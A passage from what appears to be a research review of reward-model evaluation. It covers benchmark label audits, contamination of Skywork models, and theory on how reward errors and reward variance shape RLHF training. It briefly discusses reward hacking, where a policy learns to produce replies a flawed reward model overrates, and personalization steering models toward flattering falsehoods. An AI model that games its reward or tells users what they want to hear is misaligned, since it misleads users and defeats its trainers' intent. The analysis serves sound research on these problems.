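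The first metric is the share of pairs a reward model orders correctly. The second is how often it scores the right reply highest of the four. The third, ranking consistency, is how often it ranks the four replies in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt.

A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four replies in the same order every time. Because each reply is right for only one of the four prompts, the model would pick the right reply exactly 25% of the time and order exactly 50% of the pairs correctly, though its consistency would be 100%. A general preference for formal or detailed writing therefore can't raise a model's accuracy.

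| Reward model or judge | Pairs | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four replies together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four replies together | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rating each reply from 1 to 10 | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |
| Imaginary model that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |

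On RMGAP, the best of the 24 configurations picked the right reply only about half the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 78.2 on RewardBench 2, where it also usually chooses from four replies. On RMGAP, it did best on chat (56.1%) and worst on reasoning (42.0%). The researchers had checked that the mathematics and code in the reasoning replies were correct, so only style should determine the right reply.

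Judges that rated each reply separately lost accuracy because ties count as failures. The least accurate of them, Llama 3.1 8B, picked the right reply only 9.6% of the time. Judges that ranked all four replies together had low consistency, which may be partly because the researchers shuffled the order of the replies in the prompt. The consistency metric is also stricter than most users would need. A reward model fails if a paraphrase changes how the model orders two unsuitable replies, even if the model always ranks the right one first.

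RMGAP has no human score for comparison, so it's hard to tell how many of the failures are due to the reward models. Language models checked the replies and prompts, and the researchers inspected a random 20% of the items. The styles were also chosen to be very different from each other, not because anyone had asked for them. For instance, the reply for teenagers had to be casual, wordy, highly subjective and rigorously structured.

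### Does a stated preference stand in for a person?

A reward model that does well on RMGAP can recognise which style suits a described situation. That skill is closer to following instructions than to knowing a user, who may never explain what they want or may not know it themselves. Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between these ratings and the reasons people later gave for choosing a reply. They suggest that the conversation, the models or the design of the task may have affected the answers.

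Language models are also unreliable substitutes for users. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared simulated preferences with those of real people. Detailed personas, with demographics and personality traits, produced much the same preferences as personas with no features, and many of the reasons the models gave read like impersonal guidelines. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that trained reward models' scores for personalized replies correlated only modestly with human ratings.

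Personalized RewardBench has a stronger link to real people, because its rubrics come from what users wrote. But the people who asked the questions never saw the replies. Other annotators judged how well each reply matched the rubric, and a user might care about only one of the rubric's five points, or prefer a reply that raised something they hadn't thought of. In *CoPA*, Su, Liu and colleagues began with cases where an individual's choice went against the community's consensus, and used them to derive six factors for judging personalized answers. Such choices would help with the overlap problem in Personalized RewardBench, because a model that followed the majority would get them wrong.

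None of these benchmarks is designed to test what a reward model does when a user's wishes conflict with accuracy or safety. Ma and colleagues wanted both replies in each pair to be accurate and harmless. Zhou and Li used only harmless prompts for their safety section and removed items with refusals. In PersonalRewardBench, the user's choice always counts as the right answer, so if someone consistently prefers flattering falsehoods, a reward model gets credit for scoring them higher.

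Kirk and colleagues question whether every preference is a legitimate target. Some people want chatbots to seem human, despite evidence that this can cause harm, and some preferences conflict with other people's interests. Ryan and colleagues warn that personalization could make language models more likely to tell users what they want to hear instead of the truth, and recommend separate checks against strict ethical guidelines. A benchmark could test for this tendency by pairing an accurate reply in a style the user dislikes with a false one in a style they like. RM-Bench's hard cells use a similar pairing, but without reference to a particular user.

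## Audits of benchmark labels and of unusually high scores

When a benchmark's official answer is wrong, a reward model gets the point for picking the worse reply. Land and Bikel searched for such errors in four benchmarks that test reward models or LLM judges (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench) and three multiple-choice tests of maths and science. They collected answers to 20,986 items from 114 models, six of them reward models, and looked for official answers that the stronger models tended to reject.

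### Item response theory

Psychologists use item response theory to estimate, from a table of test-takers' answers, both how able each test-taker is and how each question behaves. In the audit, the test-takers are models, and an answer counts as correct if it matches the official one. Each item has a curve that gives the probability of a match at each level of ability:

$$P(\text{model } m \text{ matches on item } i) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

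Here θ is the model's ability, on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other four quantities describe the item. The floor c is the probability of a match for a very weak model, which might be about 50% if the model has to guess between two replies. The ceiling d is the probability for an extremely strong model, normally close to 100%. The difficulty b is the ability at which the curve is halfway between c and d, and the discrimination a sets how steep the curve is at that point.

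If the official answer is wrong, stronger models should match it less often, so the curve should fall as ability rises. In the formula, this happens when the ceiling is lower than the floor. The table shows the probability of a match for two imaginary items with a floor of 0.5, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2.

| | Weak model (θ = −1) | Average model (θ = 0) | Strong model (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
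| Ceiling of 1 | 56% | 75% | 94% |
| Ceiling of 0 | 44% | 25% | 6% |

Fitting all four quantities and looking for low ceilings worked less well. Nearly two-thirds of the ceilings came out at almost exactly 1, so those items could not be ranked by suspicion. The fitting procedure also sometimes found a poor solution. For example, it gave one mislabelled RewardBench 2 item a ceiling of 0.73, although a falling curve fitted the answers better.

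Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0, and compared the results:

$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell_i(d_i = 0) - \ell_i(d_i = 1)$$

ℓ is the log probability that the fitted curve gives to a model's actual answer, averaged over the models. If Δℓ is positive, the falling curve fits better and the method flags the item. The researchers first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which the generally better models also did better, then kept those estimates fixed so that bad labels would not distort them.

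One flagged RM-Bench item asks for a JavaScript function that counts the even and odd palindromes up to a given number and returns both counts. The chosen reply ends with `return (evenCount, oddCount)`, which in JavaScript returns only the second count. For an input of 3, it gives 2 instead of [1, 2]. The rejected reply returns both counts. Stronger models presumably detect the bug that weaker ones miss, so they pick the rejected reply and the benchmark marks them wrong. The item's Δℓ is 0.385, which means that a typical model's actual answer is about 1.5 times as probable under the falling curve as under the rising one.

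### How many labels look wrong

Before fitting the curves, the researchers set aside 1,822 items, mostly ones on which every generative model gave the same answer. The method flagged 874 of the remaining 19,164.

| Benchmark | Items fitted | Items flagged | Share flagged | Subset with the highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 1,373 | 139 | 10.1% | Precise instructions, 21% |
| JudgeBench | 241 | 21 | 8.7% | Knowledge, 14% |
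| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 596 | 6.5% | Chat, hard cells, 32% |
| RewardBench | 2,126 | 86 | 4.0% | Chat, 13% |
| Three multiple-choice tests | 6,322 | 32 | 0.5% | Graduate-level science, 4% |

The 596 flags in RM-Bench represent fewer than 596 separate mistakes, because each prompt gives nine comparisons and one wrong label can affect all nine. The audit did not cover the Ties domain of RewardBench 2.

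RewardBench's Reasoning section had the lowest flag rate on any of the reward model benchmarks, with 4 flags among 1,120 items. That section includes the maths pairs on which a reward model could score well by preferring terse human solutions. An audit of labels can't detect this shortcut because nearly all of the pairs are labelled correctly.

To check the flags, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 judge each item outside the science test. They gave it the item, along with arguments from up to three models for the official answer and from up to three for the strongest alternative. It then marked the label as correct, wrong, subjective (either reply was acceptable) or uncertain. It judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. When subjective items were left out of the ranking, it judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled.

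About 710 of the flagged items have doubtful labels. There are far more unflagged items, so 3% of them is about 550 more. The method therefore seems to miss around two-fifths of the doubtful labels. Overall, doubtful labels would make up between 6% and 7% of the fitted items.

Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models reject the official answer, which requires no curve fitting, gave 91.5% precision in the top 200, compared with 95% for item response theory. Item response theory also requires a fairly large group of models. Its precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models and 97% with half of them, but it fell to 71% with seven, where the simpler ranking did slightly better.

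### Where the errors come from

Many labeling errors occur because a rule decides the label and nobody compares the replies. In many of RewardBench's LLMBar pairs, for example, the rejected reply counts as wrong because it was written for a similar but different question. In one pair, the user asks why their 3D prints keep coming loose from the printing surface. The chosen reply gives vague advice, like using a smooth surface and optimizing the temperature. The rejected reply, apparently written for a question about warping, recommends glue, a hotter print bed and checking that the bed is level. Warping and detachment have similar causes, so the rejected reply is more helpful.

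Other errors were already in the source data. One JudgeBench question is about how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its curved path, and the correct answer is 209.1 metres. When the problem became a ten-option question in MMLU-Pro, the answer key changed to 198.7, and JudgeBench inherited that key. The chosen reply in JudgeBench gives 198.7 and the rejected reply gives 202.7, so both are wrong, and the rejected reply is closer to the correct answer.

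Some items have no single best answer. For example, one RewardBench prompt asks for a creative slogan for an environmental organisation. The chosen reply is "Saving Our Planet, One Step at a Time", and the rejected one is a more poetic line about preserving nature's symphony. Land and Bikel think that such pairs may still be usable as training data, where noise averages out over many examples. In a benchmark, each such pair raises or lowers a model's score based on a matter of taste.

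### Could the strong models be wrong?

The audit assumes that stronger models are more likely to be right. If they share a mistake, the method will flag a correct label as wrong, and GPT-5.4 may well confirm their mistake because it relies on arguments from similar models. Land and Bikel repeated the analysis without GPT-5.4's own answers and got almost the same ranking. So GPT-5.4 was not simply confirming its own choices, but this result doesn't rule out a bias that all the models share.

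The most important case is RM-Bench's hard chat items, where the wrong reply has the more elaborate style. The audit flagged 32% of these items, compared with 15% of the easy chat items and 13% of the normal ones. A shared preference for long answers could have caused some of those flags.

Some of the labels are hard to defend. When a prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, the chosen reply only restates the task in one sentence, while the rejected reply contains a working program. When another prompt asks for a recipe, the chosen reply is a one-sentence description of the dish. GPT-4o sometimes removed what the user had asked for when it shortened the correct replies. This makes low scores on the hard chat cells even weaker evidence of style bias. In maths, only 3% of the hard items were flagged.

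The researchers also read all 522 items outside the science test with a Δℓ above 0.05. They found that GPT-5.4 detected many of the failures but sometimes defended an official answer when "subjective" would have been more accurate. One RewardBench 2 item required at least ten palindromes of five or more letters. The chosen reply had seven and the best of the three rejected replies had eight, but GPT-5.4 accepted the official label, apparently because it relied on other models' miscounts. The published precision figures are based on GPT-5.4's verdicts, not on the researchers' own reading.

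The science test GPQA Diamond gives some idea of how false alarms arise. Land and Bikel treated all its labels as correct because two experts had to answer each question correctly before it could enter the test, yet the method still flagged 6 of 165 questions. On these questions, weak models seem to guess while stronger ones agree on a plausible wrong answer, which produces the same falling curve as a mislabel. Land and Bikel therefore recommend using the flags to choose items for review, not to correct labels automatically.

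One of the two auditors, Sander Land, also co-wrote RewardBench 2. It had the highest share of flagged items, so the results show no obvious leniency towards it. Its format may partly explain the high share, because three supposedly wrong replies give more chances for one of them to be better than the official answer.

### A reward model that agrees with the mistakes

Mislabelled items can also help to identify suspicious scores. A model that has memorised the benchmark's answers will agree with the wrong labels, which a model that judges well would reject. Correctly labelled items can't distinguish the two models, because both get the point.

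Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored highest on RewardBench 2 in Malik and colleagues' results, agreed with 78% of the detected mislabels on the preference benchmarks, while the other reward models agreed with 38%. No reward model stood out in this way on the multiple-choice tests.

Land and Bikel suggest two explanations. One is contamination, in which test items or close copies end up in the training data. The other is over-optimization, in which developers keep the data and models that raise a benchmark score until the final model fits the benchmark's quirks in addition to the skill it is meant to test. Both produce the same pattern in the answers, so telling them apart would require comparing the training data with the benchmarks and examining how the developers chose the final model.

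A third possibility is that the model happens to follow the same rule as the benchmark builders. About 70% of the flagged preference items come from RM-Bench, and in many of these the chosen reply is too concise. A reward model trained strongly against length bias might agree with those labels without having seen them. It would then agree much less with mislabels in RM-Bench's easy cells, where the chosen reply has the more elaborate style. Comparing its agreement on the two groups would test this.

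Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe the model in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They selected 26 million preference pairs from 40 million public ones and trained several reward models of up to 8 billion parameters on them. The table compares the model with suspicious scores to the two models with the closest average scores.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Precise instructions | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard cells |
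|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.2% | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 49.1% | 82.6% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 46.2% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

All three models trained on the same pairs, so if those pairs had leaked the answers, the Qwen model of the same size should have benefited too. This counts somewhat against a simple leak, but the two 8-billion-parameter models started from different language models, which may differ in what they had already seen or could memorise.

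Agreement with mislabels can directly explain only part of the lead. The audit flagged about 9% of the RM-Bench items it checked, with domains weighted equally. If the Qwen model agreed with those labels 38% of the time instead of 78%, it would lose about 3.5 points of its 10.2-point lead. The rest could come from better judgement or from memorised answers to correctly labelled items, since scores on those items can't distinguish the two.

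The 2025 paper predates the audit, so it doesn't address the 78%. To prevent contamination, the developers removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with the opening prompt of a benchmark item. They later searched both prompts and replies for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, and had a language model discard coincidental matches. They report that this second search found no real contamination.

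The first filter can't catch a prompt with fewer than 13 words, such as "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" The audit flagged this RM-Bench prompt, for which the official answer is a refusal. The second search could catch such a prompt unless the language model dismissed the match as a coincidence. A paraphrased item could get past both. Land and Bikel could not check for overlap themselves because Skywork has not released this model's training data.

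Liu and colleagues also had an opportunity to over-optimize for benchmarks. They plot the average score on six benchmarks after each round of data selection, so they could see which changes raised it. However, they say they chose the best version of the model in each round by its accuracy on their own human-verified pairs.

### RewardBench prompts in public training data

Overlap with the original RewardBench is better documented. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Skywork-Reward* that the RewardBench team warned them about roughly 5,000 prompts in Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset they had used for training. Llama 3.1 405B had generated the dataset, and the RewardBench team suspected that this model had been trained on the benchmark's prompts, some of which come from widely used training data such as the Alpaca dataset.

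The developers then used the RewardBench team's script, which looks for shared runs of 7 to 13 words, to check several public preference datasets.

| Dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Overlapping prompts in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |

RewardBench has only 2,985 pairs, so 800 matching prompts is a large share of it. Developers had trained many open reward models, including several near the top of its leaderboard, on these datasets.

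A reward model trained on a benchmark's prompts has not necessarily seen the benchmark's answers, since the training data may contain different replies. When the developers retrained their two reward models without the overlapping Magpie Ultra pairs, the smaller model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger model's from 93.8 to 94.3. They suggest that many of the removed pairs may have conflicted with RewardBench's preferences. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they are no evidence that the overlap had inflated the scores.

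Other changes to the data raised the scores to 95.5 and 96.8. The developers did not release those models at the time because they wanted to test them in RLHF first. They said it was unclear whether the higher scores reflected a better training signal or overfitting.

Malik and colleagues suspect that some developers tuned their models to the first RewardBench, which they call "metric capture". Liu and colleagues' 2025 comparison of 31 open reward models supports this suspicion. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on newer benchmarks did not consistently rise with them. For example, QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.4 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for the older FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, but on the paper's other six benchmarks it averaged 60.1 and FsfairX averaged 64.6. Different benchmarks test different skills, so a reversal like this doesn't prove that anyone tuned a model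 to RewardBench. But 16 of the top 20 models on the RewardBench leaderboard shared a base model or had very similar training data, so their high scores are not independent evidence of progress.

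## Why equally accurate reward models can train different language models

Even if a benchmark had no wrong labels and no developer had trained on its items, its results could still be a poor guide to training. Ranking accuracy depends only on how a reward model orders the replies, while RLHF also depends on how far apart the reward model's scores are and how often the policy writes each reply.

### The same mistake with different effects

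Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which replies become more likely as a policy trains. In their model, each reply y has a number called a logit, ℓ_y, and the logits determine the probabilities:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_z e^{\ell_z}}$$

In the simplest case, training changes each logit at the rate

$$\frac{d\ell_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big), \qquad \bar r = \sum_z \pi(z)\, r(z)$$

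where r̄ is the average score of the policy's replies. Logits rise for replies that score above this average and fall for those below it. The reply's own probability multiplies the effect, so a common reply that is slightly better than average can rise faster than an excellent one that the policy rarely writes.

For example, imagine a prompt with three possible replies and two reward models that score them.

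| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the policy | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| True reward | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Score from reward model 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Score from reward model 2 | 1 | −0.1 | 0 |

Both reward models rank the replies A, C, B, when the true order is A, B, C, so their ranking accuracy is identical. The average score is 0.19 under model 1 and −0.01 under model 2. Under model 1, A's logit therefore rises at a rate of 0.05 × (1 − 0.19) = 0.0405.

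| Rate of change of the logit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on model 1 | 0.0405 | −0.1140 | 0.0735 |
| Training on model 2 | 0.0505 | −0.0540 | 0.0035 |
| Training on the true reward | 0.0355 | 0.0660 | −0.1015 |

The logit of the worthless reply, C, rises fastest under model 1, while that of the best reply, A, rises fastest under model 2. The ratio of two replies' probabilities depends on the difference between their logits, so the probability of A relative to C falls under model 1 and rises under model 2.

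These are only the initial rates, which change as the probabilities do. A has the highest score under both models, so both policies could still end up writing A. Training with either model at first makes the policy less likely to write B, which is worth 0.4, and lowers the average true reward, about six times as fast with model 1 as with model 2.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by their effect on the true reward during training. The best-known harmful error is scoring a bad reply above the best one, which leads the policy to learn to write the bad reply (reward hacking). A middling score for a bad reply can also stall training around that reply for a long time, if the score is above the policy's average and the policy writes the bad reply more often than the best one. Model 1's score of 0.4 for C is an error of this second kind.

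An error is usually benign if the wrong score is below the policy's average, because the reply then tends to become less likely anyway. The exception is when the reply is actually the best one. Errors on replies that the policy hardly ever writes are also benign, although the proof covers only extremely rare replies. For example, if a score is wrong by 1 point and the training run is short (equal to ten steps in the paper's toy experiments), the misjudged replies must have a starting probability below about one in a million for the proof to guarantee that the error changes the final probabilities by no more than 1%.

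The surprising category is beneficial errors, in which the reward model gives a mediocre reply a low score. In the example, training on the true reward raises B's probability fastest, because B is common and slightly better than average. Scoring B low prevents the policy from settling on it.

The main theorem compares training on the true reward with training on an altered reward that scores the mediocre reply lowest. If the best reply has starting probability p, the training time needed to get close to the best result is at least on the order of p^(−14/13) with the true reward, and at most on the order of 1/p with the altered one. The difference between these times grows without limit as p shrinks. Their ratio may grow much more slowly, since the ratio of the two bounds doubles only when p falls by a factor of about 8,000.

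In a toy experiment, the best of five replies had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and the rest had −1. The policy initially gave the mediocre reply a probability of 0.5 and the best one 0.05 to 0.15. When trained on the true reward, it first concentrated on the mediocre reply and stalled there. When trained on a reward that gave the mediocre reply −1 instead, it moved straight to the best one.

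The theory assumes a single prompt, training with exact gradients instead of estimates from samples, and a linear softmax policy, in which each reply has a fixed list of features and its logit is the sum of those features multiplied by learned weights. The main theorem also assumes that different replies have no features in common, so rewarding one reply has no direct effect on another's logit. In a real language model, the features of different replies overlap heavily. Shang and colleagues show that if a mediocre reply closely resembles the best one, rewarding the mediocre reply may help the policy reach the best one, and may even be necessary. A low score for a nearly correct proof, for example, could do more harm than the main theorem suggests.

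They found a similar stall when they trained a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two formatting instructions at once, such as starting with a verb or including exactly 13 numbers. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other, the half points could lead the model to learn only the easy one. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest, presumably because it too rarely followed both by chance.

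### Harm-aware accuracy

The researchers used this classification to design a new measure, called harm-aware accuracy. An item counts as correct if every rejected reply scores below the chosen reply or below the policy's average score on that prompt:

$$\text{HAcc} = \text{share of items with}\;\; \max_k r(y_k^-) < \max\{\,r(y^+),\; \bar r\,\}$$

Here y⁺ is the chosen reply, the y_k⁻ are the rejected ones, and r̄ is the policy's average reward, estimated from ten sampled replies. The measure counts a wrong ranking as correct when all the rejected replies score below r̄, so it can't be lower than ordinary ranking accuracy. It has to be recalculated for each policy, but this takes little compute compared with a training run.

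Harm-aware accuracy would not distinguish the two reward models in the example. When B is the chosen reply and C the rejected one, C's score under model 2 is 0, just above the average of −0.01, so the item counts as an error for both models. If C had scored −0.05, it would have been below the average, and the measure would not have counted the error. The measure can also miss a harmful error. If the rejected reply scores below average and the chosen reply, which is the best available, scores even lower, training pushes the policy away from both. Preference labels don't record whether a chosen reply is excellent or only better than the rejected one.

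To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They used RLOO, a method related to PPO that needs less computation and compares each sampled reply's reward with the average for the other replies to the same prompt. They took the "true" rewards from ArmoRM, itself a reward model. The table uses figures calculated from the published results. Its last two columns show how much of the best possible improvement a developer would miss by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy of each kind.

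| Policy | Rank correlation with improvement: accuracy | Rank correlation with improvement: harm-aware | Improvement missed: accuracy | Improvement missed: harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | about 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy improved the correlations for both Llama models but hardly changed them for OLMo and Qwen. For Qwen, it equalled ordinary accuracy for 10 of the 13 reward models. Qwen is a raw language model, and its own replies probably scored so low that rejected replies almost never fell below their average. With only 13 reward models, chance alone would produce a correlation above 0.3 or below -0.3 about a third of the time, so even the gains for Llama are uncertain. Giving more weight to items whose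 replies the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

One reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, had very different effects on the four policies. It agreed with ArmoRM on 82.8% of the test pairs. It improved OLMo more than any other reward model did, but it was the worst of the 13 for the other three policies. Training with it lowered Llama-3.2-1B's average reward by 1.95, while the other reward models raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT-4 judge preferred this trained Llama's answer to the original Llama's less than 1% of the time. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can't predict such differences, because it is the same whichever policy the developer trains.

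The results also depend on which reward model is used as the ground truth. For Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers repeated the test with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B in place of ArmoRM. Based on the published figures, the correlation was then 0.76 for ordinary accuracy and 0.89 for the harm-aware version. These correlations may be higher partly because the five reward models that led to the largest gains all came from the same Skywork series as the new ground-truth model. The weak correlations in the table may therefore reflect the choice of ArmoRM as much as they reflect accuracy.

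### Scores that are too close together

A reward model can rank every reply correctly and still train a policy slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, attribute this to low reward variance, which measures how widely the scores of the policy's own replies spread on a given prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

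Reward variance is half the average squared gap between the scores of two replies drawn from the policy. If the gaps are tiny, every likely reply scores close to the average, and the training signal almost vanishes.

Write v for the initial variance, averaged over the training prompts. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least

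$$t \ge c \cdot v^{-1/3}$$

where c depends on the size of the increase, the KL penalty, the maximum reply length and the policy's network. This applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own scores. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The proof shows that with low variance, the objective is nearly flat around the starting point and can't quickly become steeper. It covers policies that write one token at a time, as language models do, but it assumes exact gradients and very small steps. High variance doesn't guarantee fast training, because the theorem gives only a minimum time.

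A reward model can be perfectly accurate and still give rewards with low variance. This would happen if the earlier example had a fourth reply, gibberish that the policy almost never writes, and a reward model scored A, B, C and the gibberish at 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −1. It would rank all four correctly, but A's logit would rise at only 0.00065, about 55 times more slowly than with the true rewards, because the only large gap in scores is between the rare gibberish and the other replies.

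Two further theorems use a simpler policy in which every reply has its own logit. One shows that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can raise the true reward quickly if it scores one good reply far above everything else. The other shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the policy. If the two reward models give high scores to different good replies, a policy learns little from the one whose high-scoring reply it never generates. Razin and colleagues don't conclude that accuracy is undesirable, since inaccurate reward models are usually more prone to reward hacking. In best-of-N selection, where only the order of the scores matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

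Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so variances are comparable only if the scores are on a common scale. Razin and colleagues therefore normalized the scores from all their reward models. Normalization removes differences in units, but it may not help a reward model whose large gaps fall on the wrong replies. Shang and colleagues subtracted the average score of each training batch and divided by the batch's standard deviation. Even then, the variance on individual prompts can be low, because the usual training loss lets a reward model add a different constant to the scores for each prompt. If those constants differ widely, they account for most of the spread in the batch, and dividing by that spread shrinks the gaps between replies to the same prompt.

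Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO. ArmoRM again supplied the true rewards. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of replies from the policy and from UltraFeedback, and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's replies |
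|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's replies | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with small gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself did. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall.

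After one epoch, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's replies and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's replies. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations cover only six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but slow to train with. The paper acknowledges that including this model helps explain the negative correlations. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's replies rise together, so their results can't show which of the two matters more.

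High variance does not help if the scores are wrong. In another experiment, with four public reward models and several policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy. The scores it gave rose the most during training, but the true reward did not, because the model was inaccurate. The model with the higher initial variance can also be the worse one to start with. In the example with replies A, B and C, reward model 1 gives the worse start, although its initial variance is 0.070 and reward model 2's is 0.056. Shang and colleagues make a similar point about their main theorem, in which the true reward starts with higher variance than the altered one, but the variance collapses once the policy concentrates on the mediocre reply.

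### Accuracy and policy regret

In an earlier and more favourable test of accuracy, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how much a policy loses by training on an imperfect reward model instead of the true reward. They call this loss policy regret. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each of the ten then took a turn as the truth while the other nine served as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they calculated

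$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

where J is the average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised on the imperfect reward model, and π* is the one optimised on the truth. A value of 1 means that nothing was lost. With RewardBench's prompts and replies, accuracy had a rank correlation with this ratio of 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate reward models therefore tended to give better policies, but results still varied considerably among reward models of similar accuracy.

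These correlations are much higher than those in the other two papers' tests with ArmoRM as the ground truth, probably in part because Wen and colleagues' ten reward models all have the same base model and differ only in the proportion of flipped labels. Accuracy therefore captures most of the differences between them. Reward models from different developers also differ in their biases and in the spread of their scores.

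Wen and colleagues also worked out an ideal case in which accuracy would be enough. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Let d be the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true reward. When selection raises the score by one point, the true reward then rises by d points on average. The paper solves for the link to accuracy numerically, but the formula simplifies to

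$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}$$

where π is the ordinary constant. With 75% accuracy, half of each point gained is real. With 90% accuracy, about 90% of it is, and with 60%, only about a tenth. The reward models in the experiment did not all follow this curve. With one of them as the truth, true reward hardly fell as best-of-N selection became stronger. With another, it fell for nearly all the imperfect models, including some with similar accuracy to models in the first case. Their errors can't have been simple independent noise.

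How well accuracy predicted results depended on the test replies. Using replies from the policy itself did not consistently improve the prediction. For best-of-N, they gave a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.75 for RewardBench's original replies. For PPO, the figures were 0.65 and 0.61. The quality of the replies mattered more than their source. The most useful pairs for best-of-N contained a middling reply and a poor one, while those for PPO contained a very good reply and a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring replies. Many of RewardBench's easier pairs have a much larger difference in quality.

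Using five replies per prompt instead of two raised the correlations slightly. When the total number of replies was fixed, adding replies to each prompt generally helped more than adding prompts, which supports the move from pairs to sets of four in RewardBench 2. But ranking more replies takes more comparisons. In a simulation with a fixed labelling budget, extra replies still helped for best-of-N but made little difference for PPO.

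Wen and colleagues also checked whether accuracy in one of RewardBench's categories predicts results on prompts from that category. In best-of-N selection, it usually did. Accuracy on maths, for example, correlated at 0.61 with results on maths prompts and at most 0.56 with results elsewhere. After PPO, its correlation with maths results was only 0.15, and code was the only one of the five categories tested where accuracy predicted results best in its own category. They suggest that training on one type of prompt affects the policy's replies to others, an effect that separate category scores can't capture.

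## Whether benchmark scores predict results in selection and training

Developers usually consult a benchmark to decide which reward model to use. To check whether the scores help, researchers use each of several reward models to select replies or train a policy, then compare the results with the benchmark's ranking. So far, scores have predicted selection results fairly well. The evidence on training is mixed, and the training studies cover at most 17 reward models.

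### Picking the best of several replies

Malik and colleagues ran the largest test of selection. Ai2's Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had not yet had preference training, wrote 16 replies to each question in seven evaluations. These cover maths (GSM8K and MATH), coding (HumanEval+), following exact instructions (IFEval), factual recall (PopQA), mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) and general chat (AlpacaEval 2). Each of 113 reward models picked the reply it scored highest, and the researchers graded the picks as if they were Tulu's only answers.

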